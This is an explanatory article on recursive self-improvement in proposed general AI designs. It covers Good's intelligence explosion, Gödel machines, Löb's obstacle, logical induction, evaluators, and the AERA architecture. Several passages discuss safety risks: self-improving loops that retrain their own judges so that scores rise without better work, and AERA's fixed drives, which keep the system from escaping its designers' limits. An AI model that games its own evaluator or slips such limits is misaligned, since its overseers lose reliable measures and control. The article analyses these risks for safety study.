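# Recursive self-improvement in proposed general AI architectures: mechanisms and safety questions

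## What does it mean for an AI design to improve itself recursively?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system then makes the next improvement. The idea appears in many designs for general AI, meaning AI that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. It is attractive because if a modest system can improve itself, its builders don't have to work out the finished design in advance. But self-improvement also makes the system hard to vouch for, because the version that runs later is not the one people tested at the start.

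Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 1965 onwards, including two that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished in 2026. In Clark's "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor unaided. In his "prosaic" version, productivity gains at AI companies compound, so a company improves itself with people still involved.

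*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more usable definition for judging a particular design. A system performs recursive self-improvement when it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed system both for later tasks and for further modifications. A chatbot that rereads its draft answer and corrects a mistake does not qualify, because it keeps nothing once the conversation ends. A model that trains once on text it wrote has modified itself, perhaps for the better, but the process is recursive only if the retrained model helps produce the next change.

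### Good's argument and its hidden premise

Most discussion of recursive self-improvement starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Its successors could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Later quotations of the passage often drop Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

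The definition establishes only that the machine could design one better machine. An explosion also requires each gain to make the next at least as easy, a premise Good did not state. This premise is not obviously true, because a cleverer designer also has the harder task of designing something better than itself. Good seems to have thought the difficulty slight. He guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

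The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the premise explicit in *The Singularity*. Chalmers starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than both its maker and any human, and calls its lead over its maker δ. The argument requires every machine in the sequence to create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. Chalmers justifies each step with a "proportionality thesis", which states that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

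Chalmers lists ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might be no better at design. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the halving continued, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. J. Storrs Hall similarly points out that people may be able to create an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind may be able to do the same, without either being capable of unlimited self-improvement.

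Chalmers replies by weakening the thesis. It only has to hold for one kind of system over, say, a hundred steps, rather than for all systems and without limit. It can also concern an ability other than general intelligence, as long as having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. Chalmers suggests programming as a candidate. Weakening the thesis makes it easier to believe but provides no evidence that it is true.

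In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks the record of research points the other way. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. But this comparison covers only human researchers, whose native ability stayed roughly the same as their problems got harder. A self-improving system also becomes a better researcher, and whether it improves faster than its problems get harder has to be measured.

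### Seed AI

Good's machine starts above the human level. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) described a system that could start lower. He wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", which he explained as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. Cunningham reproduces a later definition by Yudkowsky, in which a seed AI is designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

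Unlike the machine Good imagined, which designs other machines, a seed AI works on its own parts, and its design requires it to understand itself. This matters because a seed AI's discoveries could change the system that makes them. Human knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace for thousands of years, but the brains that produce it have hardly changed.

According to Yudkowsky, true recursive self-improvement appears only after a system has considerable general intelligence and understands how its parts make up the whole. Chalmers allowed that self-improvement could in principle begin well below the human level. He cited the Gödel machine, a 2003 design that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, which was still unimplemented in 2010.

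### What a system can change

Most self-improving systems of 2026 are built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A language model acts as an agent when it pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result, rather than answering one question and stopping. For example, it might open a file, edit a line, run the program and read the error message.

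The surrounding harness of prompts, tools, memory and program code turns the model into an agent. Memory is information stored outside the weights that the agent can look up later. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that both outsiders and the agent itself can inspect and edit a harness. They regard an agent's changes to its own harness as the most concrete form of self-rewriting.

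The least invasive way for an AI system to modify itself is to change its memory. ReasoningBank, for example, extracts strategies from its successful and failed attempts and stores them for reuse. An agent can also revise its written instructions or its "skills", which are reusable procedures for particular kinds of task. A deeper change is to rewrite its program modules. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code of a coding agent and keeps an archive of the versions it has evaluated. Changes to weights are deeper still and harder for a person to read. In SEAL, a model writes its own training material, trains on it, and is rewarded according to how well the retrained model performs.

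Some designs also change the improvement procedure, the part of the system that proposes, tests and accepts changes. Hyperagents, for instance, allows changes to both the agent that does the tasks and the "meta-agent" that suggests improvements to it. Few designs set out to change the system's goals, and Chen and colleagues classify methods on the assumption that the objective is given. That assumption may not hold where a system's goals exist only as a passage in its prompt or a tendency in its weights, because a change meant to improve performance can also alter them.

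### One turn of the loop

Whichever part changes, the process has the same four steps: propose, test, accept, and install. For example, a hypothetical coding agent solves 40 of 100 programming tasks. It reads the records of its failures, finds that its file viewer cuts off long files, and proposes a new viewer. It tests a copy of itself with the new viewer on the same tasks, and the copy solves 42. The change passes an acceptance rule, such as "keep any change that raises the score". The agent installs the new viewer, and the resulting version is its successor.

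Zhou and colleagues express this in symbols. The system in round *t*, Aₜ, consists of a model and a harness. A function P takes Aₜ and produces a candidate, a function F returns the candidate with feedback on it, and a function R compares the candidate and feedback with the current system to determine Aₜ₊₁. R therefore covers both acceptance and installation. The recursion lies in P, because the system produced by one round constructs the candidate in the next.

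How much this matters depends on the change. The new viewer helps the agent read long files, which may include its own source code, so it may improve the agent's next proposal. A change that only improved the layout of the agent's reports would not improve later proposals. The loop would still be recursive in form, but its gains would add up rather than compound.

The testing step is easy to underrate. If an agent had an independent 40% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about five tasks, even if the agent stayed the same. A rise from 40 to 42 could therefore be luck, and a system that installs every change followed by such a rise will accumulate changes that do nothing.

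### Who decides what counts as better

The evaluator is whatever determines whether one version is better than another, and may be a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues centre their survey on it because "improvement" has no meaning until something defines "better". They rank evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, and find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator is strong. This fits an influential earlier result they cite, that language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and that trying could make their answers worse.

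Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish two kinds of process. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. The coding agent with its 100 tasks is an example. Anyone can check its progress, which is capped at 100 solved tasks. In "open-ended recursive self-improvement", the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, with no fixed external standard. For example, if a second model judges the agent's work and the agent can retrain that model, a rising score may mean better work or a more lenient judge, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Chen and colleagues would therefore class much of what Zhou and colleagues call recursive self-improvement as bounded self-refinement. The broader usage is more convenient for comparing designs, provided it is always clear whether the evaluator can change.

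Designs also differ in what people do while the loop runs. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result selects the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system proposes, accepts and installs changes without human review. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed is bounded and has a human on the loop. However, their sample consists of published papers, so it includes AI companies' internal work only where the companies chose to publish it.

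A closed loop can have a fixed evaluator. For example, an agent might run unattended while every change must pass a proof checker that the agent cannot alter. A person might also approve each edit to a system that rewrites its own tests, but this approval gives less protection than it appears to if the person relies on those tests. Chen and colleagues see the greatest safety stakes in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators, which have neither an outside standard nor a human reviewer.

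### Ten rounds

The coding agent also shows the effect of Good's hidden premise. Suppose it starts by solving 40 tasks out of 100 and goes through ten rounds, with each version building the next. If it gains 2 tasks in the first round and each later gain is *r* times the one before, its score after *n* rounds is 40 + 2(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

| Each gain compared with the last | Gain in round 10 | Solved after 5 rounds | Solved after 10 rounds | If the pattern continued |
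|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same (*r* = 1) | 2 | 50 | 60 | All 100 after 30 rounds |
| 10% larger (*r* = 1.1) | 4.7 | about 52 | about 72 | All 100 in round 15 |
| 20% smaller (*r* = 0.8) | 0.3 | about 47 | about 49 | Never above 50 |

The loop is equally recursive in every row, so recursion alone does not imply an explosion. Under the literal form of Good's premise, in which each gain is as easy as the last, the score rises by the same amount each round. Growth accelerates only if the gains get larger or if the rounds get shorter as the agent gets faster. After five rounds, the scores still lie within about six tasks of one another, which is little more than the noise in a single test, so a short run is weak evidence of which pattern holds.

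*r* also need not stay constant. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. The explosion argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. A count of solved tasks has this weakness, since the last ten tasks may be far harder than the first forty.

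As of December 2026, parts of the loop are in routine use. Models revise their own outputs, train on data they generated and rewrite their own harnesses, and AI writes most of the new code at some of the companies that develop it. People still set the direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them in choosing goals, and that no system yet autonomously designs and develops its successor.

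## How could a machine prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

The strictest acceptance rule for a self-improving system is to install a change only after proving that it will help. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) turned this rule into a complete design, the Gödel machine. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves, much as the machine's proofs refer to its own code. The evidence for the design consists of theorems, which hold only under their assumptions.

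### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine has a lifetime of *T* time steps, during which it receives inputs, produces outputs and collects rewards. Its aim at any moment is to maximise utility, typically the expected sum of all the rewards still to come:

*u* = E[*r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and E is an average over the ways the environment might respond. Time spent computing counts against the machine, because it uses up steps that could have earned reward. A designer can choose another utility function, such as worst-case reward, if it has an exact formal definition.

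The machine's initial software has two parts. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can use any existing learning method, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it and searches for a program that would rewrite the machine's software, together with a proof that running this program is worthwhile.

Proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as true. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the contents of memory. Other axioms give the text of the initial software, including the proof searcher, so the machine can reason about its own code. The software can include this description of itself without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing itself. The environment axioms restrict how the world may respond, and they can be as weak as the assumption that its responses follow some computable probability distribution.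 The remaining axioms cover rewards, the cost of each operation, the utility function, and ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

The searcher builds its proofs by running small programs. These can alter a proof only through six fixed instructions, which do things like adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording the present contents of part of the memory as a fact. None of the six can insert a step that does not follow, so a finished proof needs no separate check. The search ends when the last line of a proof has a particular form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

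*u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the new program. That program can overwrite everything except a few hardware items, such as the clock. It can even overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms.

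### Why switching has to beat searching

Suppose the machine is working through a queue of tasks, and its utility is the time it saves. A candidate rewrite takes 500 seconds to install and then saves 4 seconds on every task. With 1,000 tasks left, installing it saves a net 3,500 seconds. With 100 tasks left, it loses 100 seconds. The break-even point is 125 tasks. The rewrite's code is identical in both cases, so a proof about the code alone could not show whether the rewrite is an improvement, and the axioms have to cover the environment as well.

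A net gain of 3,500 seconds does not by itself justify the switch, because a machine that waits keeps its proof searcher running and may find a better rewrite. Suppose that 50 tasks later it would find one that also takes 500 seconds to install but saves 6 seconds a task compared with the original software. Waiting for it would gain 6 × 950 − 500 = 5,200 seconds. Installing the 4-second rewrite now and replacing it after 50 tasks would gain 4 × 50 + 6 × 950 − 1,000 = 4,900 seconds. The target theorem is therefore false for the 4-second rewrite, and the machine should not install it. If the better rewrite were 400 tasks away, installing both would gain 4,200 seconds and waiting would gain 3,100, so the machine should switch at once.

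The global optimality theorem generalises this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any switch that follows from a proof of the target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later. This is because "do not switch" already includes everything the unmodified machine might find and install in future, so a proof that switching is better is a proof that it beats all of those possibilities together. A system that accepted any immediate gain could get stuck with a small improvement that blocked a larger one, and Schmidhuber shows that the Gödel machine avoids this.

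The target theorem also covers later changes that the new software makes to itself. The utility of switching includes all the consequences of switching, so a proof of the theorem already accounts for the risk that a good first change leads to a disastrous second one. No separate overseer is needed to check the later changes.

"Globally optimal" is relative to what this particular searcher would have found, so a better program may exist that it would never find. A machine that never proves anything never changes, yet it still satisfies the theorem. A proof of improvement also doesn't show that the machine has gained a new kind of ability. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a change raises utility from a proof that the agent can now solve tasks beyond the reach of its resources.

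Axioms can be consistent and still be false. If the environment axioms imply that 1,000 tasks remain when only 100 will arrive, the machine can produce a valid proof that a change is an improvement and then lose 100 seconds by making the change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to a self-improvement program based on introspection by proving that program equivalent to a Gödel machine. The extended guarantee therefore depends on the same assumptions as the original.

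### What the machine has to ignore

Schmidhuber concedes that some useful changes may have no proof, and that the machine has to ignore them even with unlimited computing power. This follows from Gödel's result that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber is not much troubled by this, because he thinks people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems too quick, since engineers routinely adopt changes that worked in trials without a proof that they will keep working. A Gödel machine cannot accept a change on trial results alone.

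*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no universal certifier of improvements can exist, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. In rough outline, if a certifier gave the right verdict on every possible modification, someone could write a modification that runs the certifier on its own text, makes the agent worse if the verdict is "improvement", and makes it better otherwise. Either verdict would be wrong. Schmidhuber answered an older result of this type by saying that it concerns infinitely many cases, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its life. His reply is fair as far as it goes, because proofs about many particular changes may still be possible even though no procedure can judge every change.

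The other limit is time, because a machine cannot benefit from a proof that it fails to find before it stops running. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving each a share that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose the program that would find the first useful proof is ten instructions long, with 32 possible instructions for each place. Its share of the time is about one part in 10¹⁵. If the program takes a million steps, and the machine performs a billion steps a second, the search could take more than 30,000 years.

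Schmidhuber proves that this method has the best possible order of complexity, meaning that, apart from a constant factor, its running time grows no faster with the difficulty of the problem than that of the best proof-writing program. In the example this factor is 10¹⁵. He points out that the machine could rewrite its own searcher to reduce such factors, and that some of the necessary proofs may be easy. For instance, to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine need not calculate its future reward, only show that the change saves more than the trivial amount of time it takes to make. But the original, slow searcher still has to find the first such proof.

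As of December 2026, nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Several recent systems use the name but don't prove that their changes to themselves are improvements. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes one of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, as a step toward a true Gödel machine rather than an actual one.

Proof-checked self-modification works on a small scale. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that lets the program it is running change the interpreter's rules. A change takes effect only if it comes with a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that the new rules extend the old ones without altering any result they already gave. One change that passes lets a number act as a multiplier, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 + 2 still gives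 3. A change that would double every numerical result fails because no such proof exists.

Amin suggests that language models could write both the changes and the proofs, so that people would need to trust only the small proof checker. This makes proofs easier to obtain than they were in 2003. However, Amin's system proves that a change has not broken anything that worked before, which is much easier to state than the claim that the new version will do better for as long as it runs.

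### Approving a successor without predicting it

The hardest change for a Gödel machine to justify is a rewrite of its own proof searcher. The new searcher will make further changes, and the present machine cannot work out what they will be. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, compares the machine to the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov. They could not predict its moves, but they could examine how it searched for them and conclude that it would search effectively for ways to win.

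Vingean reflection is abstract reasoning about a more capable successor, without predicting its actions in detail. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares (2015) explain that a self-improving agent needs such reasoning because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. The usual mathematical model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not include this limit. Fallenstein and Soares therefore study agents that act on formal proofs. They doubt that real agents will rely entirely on proofs, but consider this the best available model of abstract reasoning.

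In that model, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 causes serious trouble. Let *S* be a formal system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, and write □φ for "*S* proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If *S* proves □φ → φ, then *S* proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, *S* can prove "if *S* proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it also proves. For example, if *S* could prove "if *S* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it would also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

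The proof uses a statement that refers to itself. A standard construction gives a statement ψ that *S* proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or in words, "if *S* proves this statement, then φ". Assume that *S* proves □φ → φ.

1. If *S* proves ψ, it also proves the equivalent statement □ψ → φ. It proves □ψ as well, because it can verify its own proof of ψ. From these two it proves φ. *S* can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
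2. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives a proof in *S* of □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *S* proves ψ.
4. *S* can verify that proof, so it proves □ψ. Step 2 then gives φ.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) apply the theorem to agents that build other agents. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building a very similar agent with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. Suppose a parent agent with goal *G* takes an action *b* only if *S* proves *b* → *G*. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, using the same *S*, but searches for proofs faster.

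The parent cannot list the actions that its successor will take. What it does know is the successor's rule, that the successor takes an action *b* only when □(*b* → *G*) holds. To conclude that the successor's actions really lead to *G*, the parent needs a further step for every possible *b*:

□(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*)

Löb's theorem restricts statements of this kind. *S* proves one only where it already proves *b* → *G*, so the parent would have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take is a good one, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A system that demands proof cannot, in general, approve a successor that reasons with equal strength, because even if the successor's every action would be correct, the parent cannot prove it.

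A Gödel machine meets the obstacle as soon as it considers even a slightly modified proof searcher. The natural argument for the change is that the new searcher will install only rewrites that it has proved useful. But to conclude that those rewrites are in fact useful, the machine has to assume that what its own system proves is true. This is consistent with the global optimality theorem, which covers only what follows once the machine has proved the target theorem. The obstacle is a reason to expect that such proofs will often not exist for changes to the proof searcher. A change may escape the obstacle if the new searcher provably produces the same proofs in the same order, only sooner, because the machine can then compare the two searchers directly without assuming that the proofs are true.

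### A ladder of trust

One way around the obstacle is to let each successor reason with a weaker system than its parent. Start with a basic system *S*₀, and let *S*₁ be *S*₀ with the added axiom that whatever *S*₀ proves is true. Define *S*₂ from *S*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses *S*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *S*₉, which can approve one that uses *S*₈. After ten changes, the agent uses *S*₀ and can't approve another successor by this route. Starting with a higher system allows more changes, but the number is always finite. This is also an odd form of self-improvement, since each generation is logically weaker than the one before.

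An endless sequence of proof systems, each able to prove the next one sound, would remove the limit on the number of successors but can create a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way, as does every later one, and nobody ever presses the button.

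Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they regard the underlying puzzles as only partly addressed. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes constructions that avoid both the obstacle and the procrastination paradox. In one of them, "parametric polymorphism", the agent reasons with an unspecified number in place of its position on the ladder, which lets parent and successor use the same rule. The obstacle therefore does not prove that self-modifying agents must stop. The remaining dissatisfaction is harder to state precisely, but part of it concerns whether an agent can trust its own reasoning for the same sort of reasons it would trust any other reliable system, rather than because of an axiom designed for the purpose.

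These solutions are also limited to agents that reason by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism only crudely to uncertain environments and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

### Trust without certainty

Another approach to the obstacle uses probabilities. Löb's theorem concerns systems that assert that everything they prove is true, and an agent that thinks its conclusions are very probably right makes a weaker claim. A 2013 result on systems that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities raised hopes for this approach. But *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which discusses that result, cautions that it did not resolve the obstacle. Resolving it would take a version that a computer could run and a worked-out account of a self-modifying agent using it.

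Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Their logical inductor treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The central requirement is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept making the same detectable mistake, some strategy would exploit it, so the inductor has to learn to correct it.

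Several kinds of self-trust follow. Let *f* be any computable function, however fast it grows. The probability that the inductor assigns on day *n* to there being no contradiction among proofs of up to *f*(*n*) symbols approaches 1 as *n* increases, provided that its underlying system is in fact consistent. It never becomes certain that no contradiction exists at any length, which is the sort of general claim that Gödel's work puts out of reach. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result about later beliefs that, in simplified form, is:

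E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, then under that supposition it already gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. This is close to what the parent agent needed but could not prove, which was a reason to rely on conclusions it had not yet reached.

Statements designed to cause paradoxes do not break the method. One example is "on day *n* the inductor will give this statement a probability below 80%", which is false if the inductor gives it a probability of 80% or more and true otherwise. As *n* grows, the inductor's probability settles so close to 80% that no efficient strategy can tell which side it will fall on. This stability makes the self-trust result slightly less precise, because the result uses a gradual threshold at *p* instead of a sharp one.

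Logical induction does not settle whether a machine should install a particular change today. Its guarantees hold in the limit, and there is no computable bound on how long the inductor takes to get close. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". The method forms beliefs but does not choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought. It also justifies trust in the same procedure after more computation, but a self-modifying agent must judge a procedure it has changed.

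Work on decisions has moved more slowly, and twelve years after the original paper, the positive results for probabilistic agents were still sketches. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but notes that this did not show when such agents do preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its circumstances.

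### From proofs to tests

In practice, self-improving systems accept changes based on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses benchmark scores instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's design requires. Testing lets a system adopt useful changes that nobody could prove useful, and removes the need to write down axioms for the whole environment.

Testing covers less than proof. A proof applies to every situation that the axioms allow, while a test covers only the tasks in it and supports only an inference about others. Testing also omits the comparison with further search. A benchmark shows whether a candidate beats the current version, so in the earlier example the rewrite that saves 4 seconds a task would pass even if a better one were 50 tasks away.

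Tests also let some useless changes through by luck, as the noise in the coding agent's scores suggested. If a system has a 5% chance of accepting each useless change, it has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one out of 20. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate and limit the total risk across the whole sequence of changes. A simple way to do this would be to divide a total risk of 5% equally among 20 tests, so that each had only a 0.25% chance of accepting a useless change. Under ordinary statistical assumptions, detecting the same real gain equally reliably would then take about twice as much testing. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and doing more testing in numerical and synthetic experiments. Their certificate covers only the objective that the designers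 chose to measure.

Relying on tests instead of proof loses the most when the change affects the improvement procedure. In a Gödel machine, a proof of the target theorem, if the machine could find one, would also cover all later changes, which a test result does not. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a new improvement procedure may explore changes that the old one excluded, or relax the criteria for accepting them, so people must recheck any guarantee they established for the old procedure.

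## How do designs for general intelligence plan to rewrite their own modules?

A design that drops the Gödel machine's proof requirement needs another way to determine whether to keep a change. Its builders must also decide what the system stores as changeable code, what triggers a change, and what remains fixed.

Three proposals for whole AI systems take very different approaches. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a control system that grows a large set of tiny programs from a small starting kit. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents Hyperon as a route to human-level AI and beyond. Hyperon keeps knowledge and programs in a single graph that the programs can edit. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a network of language-model agents that suggest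 changes to themselves, and a separate authority that decides on those changes.

| | AERA | Hyperon | Yang's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable code | Small rules that predict events and suggest actions | Programs that share a graph with the system's knowledge | Memory, skills, prompts and, at higher risk, weights |
| Trigger | A failed prediction or an unexpected success | Instructions in the programs; later, a search for better designs | A repeated, measurable weakness |
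| What decides | Each rule's record of correct predictions | Tests before installation, in a planned outer layer | External tests of performance, safety and risk |
| What stays fixed | The engine that runs the rules, and the top-level goals | The core algorithms, until the system passes the human level | Permissions, evaluator, audit log and shutdown |
| Evidence | Two experiments with a prototype | Early software, and one agent's conversations | No implementation |

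### Programs small enough to throw away

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, meaning that the system makes and replaces its own parts, acts from its own goals, and can observe its own operation. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, but AERA works in almost the opposite way to his Gödel machine. It constantly adds and deletes very small pieces of code, choosing which to keep based on experience rather than proof.

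Each piece of AERA is a rule that links two patterns. For example, a rule might link grabbing a cube to the cube moving with the hand. AERA can use this rule forwards to predict that the cube will move after it observes a grab, or backwards to turn the goal of moving the cube into the sub-goal of grabbing it. By learning to predict events, AERA therefore also learns how to bring them about, and it uses chains of rules as plans.

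AERA creates new rules when a prediction fails or when a goal succeeds although no rule predicted it. It searches its recent inputs for earlier events that might have caused the outcome, builds a rule from each candidate, and tries the rules out. Nivel and colleagues call this closer to guessing than to proving, and the design relies on later evidence to remove bad guesses.

In one example, AERA has to find a bus to Reykjavik University. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates both get there. AERA keeps "yellow" and "19" and replaces the plate with a variable, so the rule covers any yellow 19. When a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 then fail to get there, AERA adds a rule that yellow buses do not go to the university, with an exception for number 19. It discards rules that later prove redundant or wrong.

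### Keeping what predicts well

AERA decides which rules to keep by scoring their predictions:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

AERA scores a rule's reliability by dividing its correct predictions by its total predictions plus 1. The added 1 keeps new rules from scoring too high on little evidence. A rule that has made one prediction, correctly, scores 0.5, while a rule with 90 correct predictions out of 100 scores 0.89. If a rule's reliability falls below a first threshold, it keeps making predictions but the rest of the system ignores them, which gives the rule a chance to recover. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

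A long record could protect a rule that has gone out of date. If a rule had been right 900 times out of 1,000 and then always failed because the world had changed, it would take 800 of these failures to bring its reliability down to 0.5. AERA therefore makes these decisions as if every rule had the same, smaller number of observations behind it.

Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA needs no special protection against destructive rewrites. A new rule starts with a low score, so it can't displace established rules until it has a good record, and AERA removes a rule that is in use only after it fails. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of one bad change wrecking the system, but it works less well for rare events. AERA also deletes the rules that have gone unused for longest, so an accurate rule about a once-a-year emergency could disappear before anyone needs it. Nivel and colleagues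 concede that the rewrites would be useless in an environment too deceptive or hostile to learn from.

AERA uses the same scores to allocate computing time. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of the rules behind it, so a chain of three rules at 0.9 each gives about 0.73. To set a job's priority, AERA multiplies this likelihood by the urgency of the matter and also factors in how much the rule contributes to current goals. Low-priority jobs wait when computing power is short and may never run. AERA uses any spare power to follow up more speculative possibilities.

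AERA's learning tasks compete with its other tasks in the same queue. If its success rate for a class of predictions drops without explanation, AERA gives higher priority to building new rules for that class. Existing rules also affect which inputs it saves as possible causes, so what it has learned shapes what it learns next. This is enough to make the process recursive in Zhou and colleagues' sense, although the algorithm that builds the rules never changes.

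That algorithm belongs to the executive, the fixed engine that runs everything else. The programmer also writes the top-level goals, called drives, and a few starting rules that connect each drive to something observable. Nivel and colleagues don't let the system rewrite how it manages these motivations, because a system that could do so might escape the limits its designers set. The word "bounded" in their title refers to this restriction.

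AERA records its own operation as input, so it can form rules about itself, and the executive lets these rules adjust some of the executive's settings. An overloaded system could raise the thresholds for keeping rules or lower the priority of some drives. The wording of those drives would stay the same, but they would have less influence on what the system does. Nivel and colleagues had built these self-control functions by 2013 but did not use them in the prototype they tested.

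### Learning an interview by watching one

The prototype, S1, learned to take part in a conversation between two people. Two of its developers talked in a simulated videoconference, where each saw the other as an avatar. Motion sensors and microphones gave S1 real-time data on their movements, words and tone of voice. After watching for a while, S1 replaced one of them, as either interviewer or interviewee.

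S1 started with four commands (move a hand, grab, release and point), rules about what these commands do, categories for its sensory data, and a few goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, and S1 could detect that it had succeeded when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question.

In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table by pointing and using simple sentences such as "put it there". After watching for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, S1 played both roles without an error. Among other things, it had learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, that "it" refers to the object just mentioned, and that asking the other person to move an object gets it moved.

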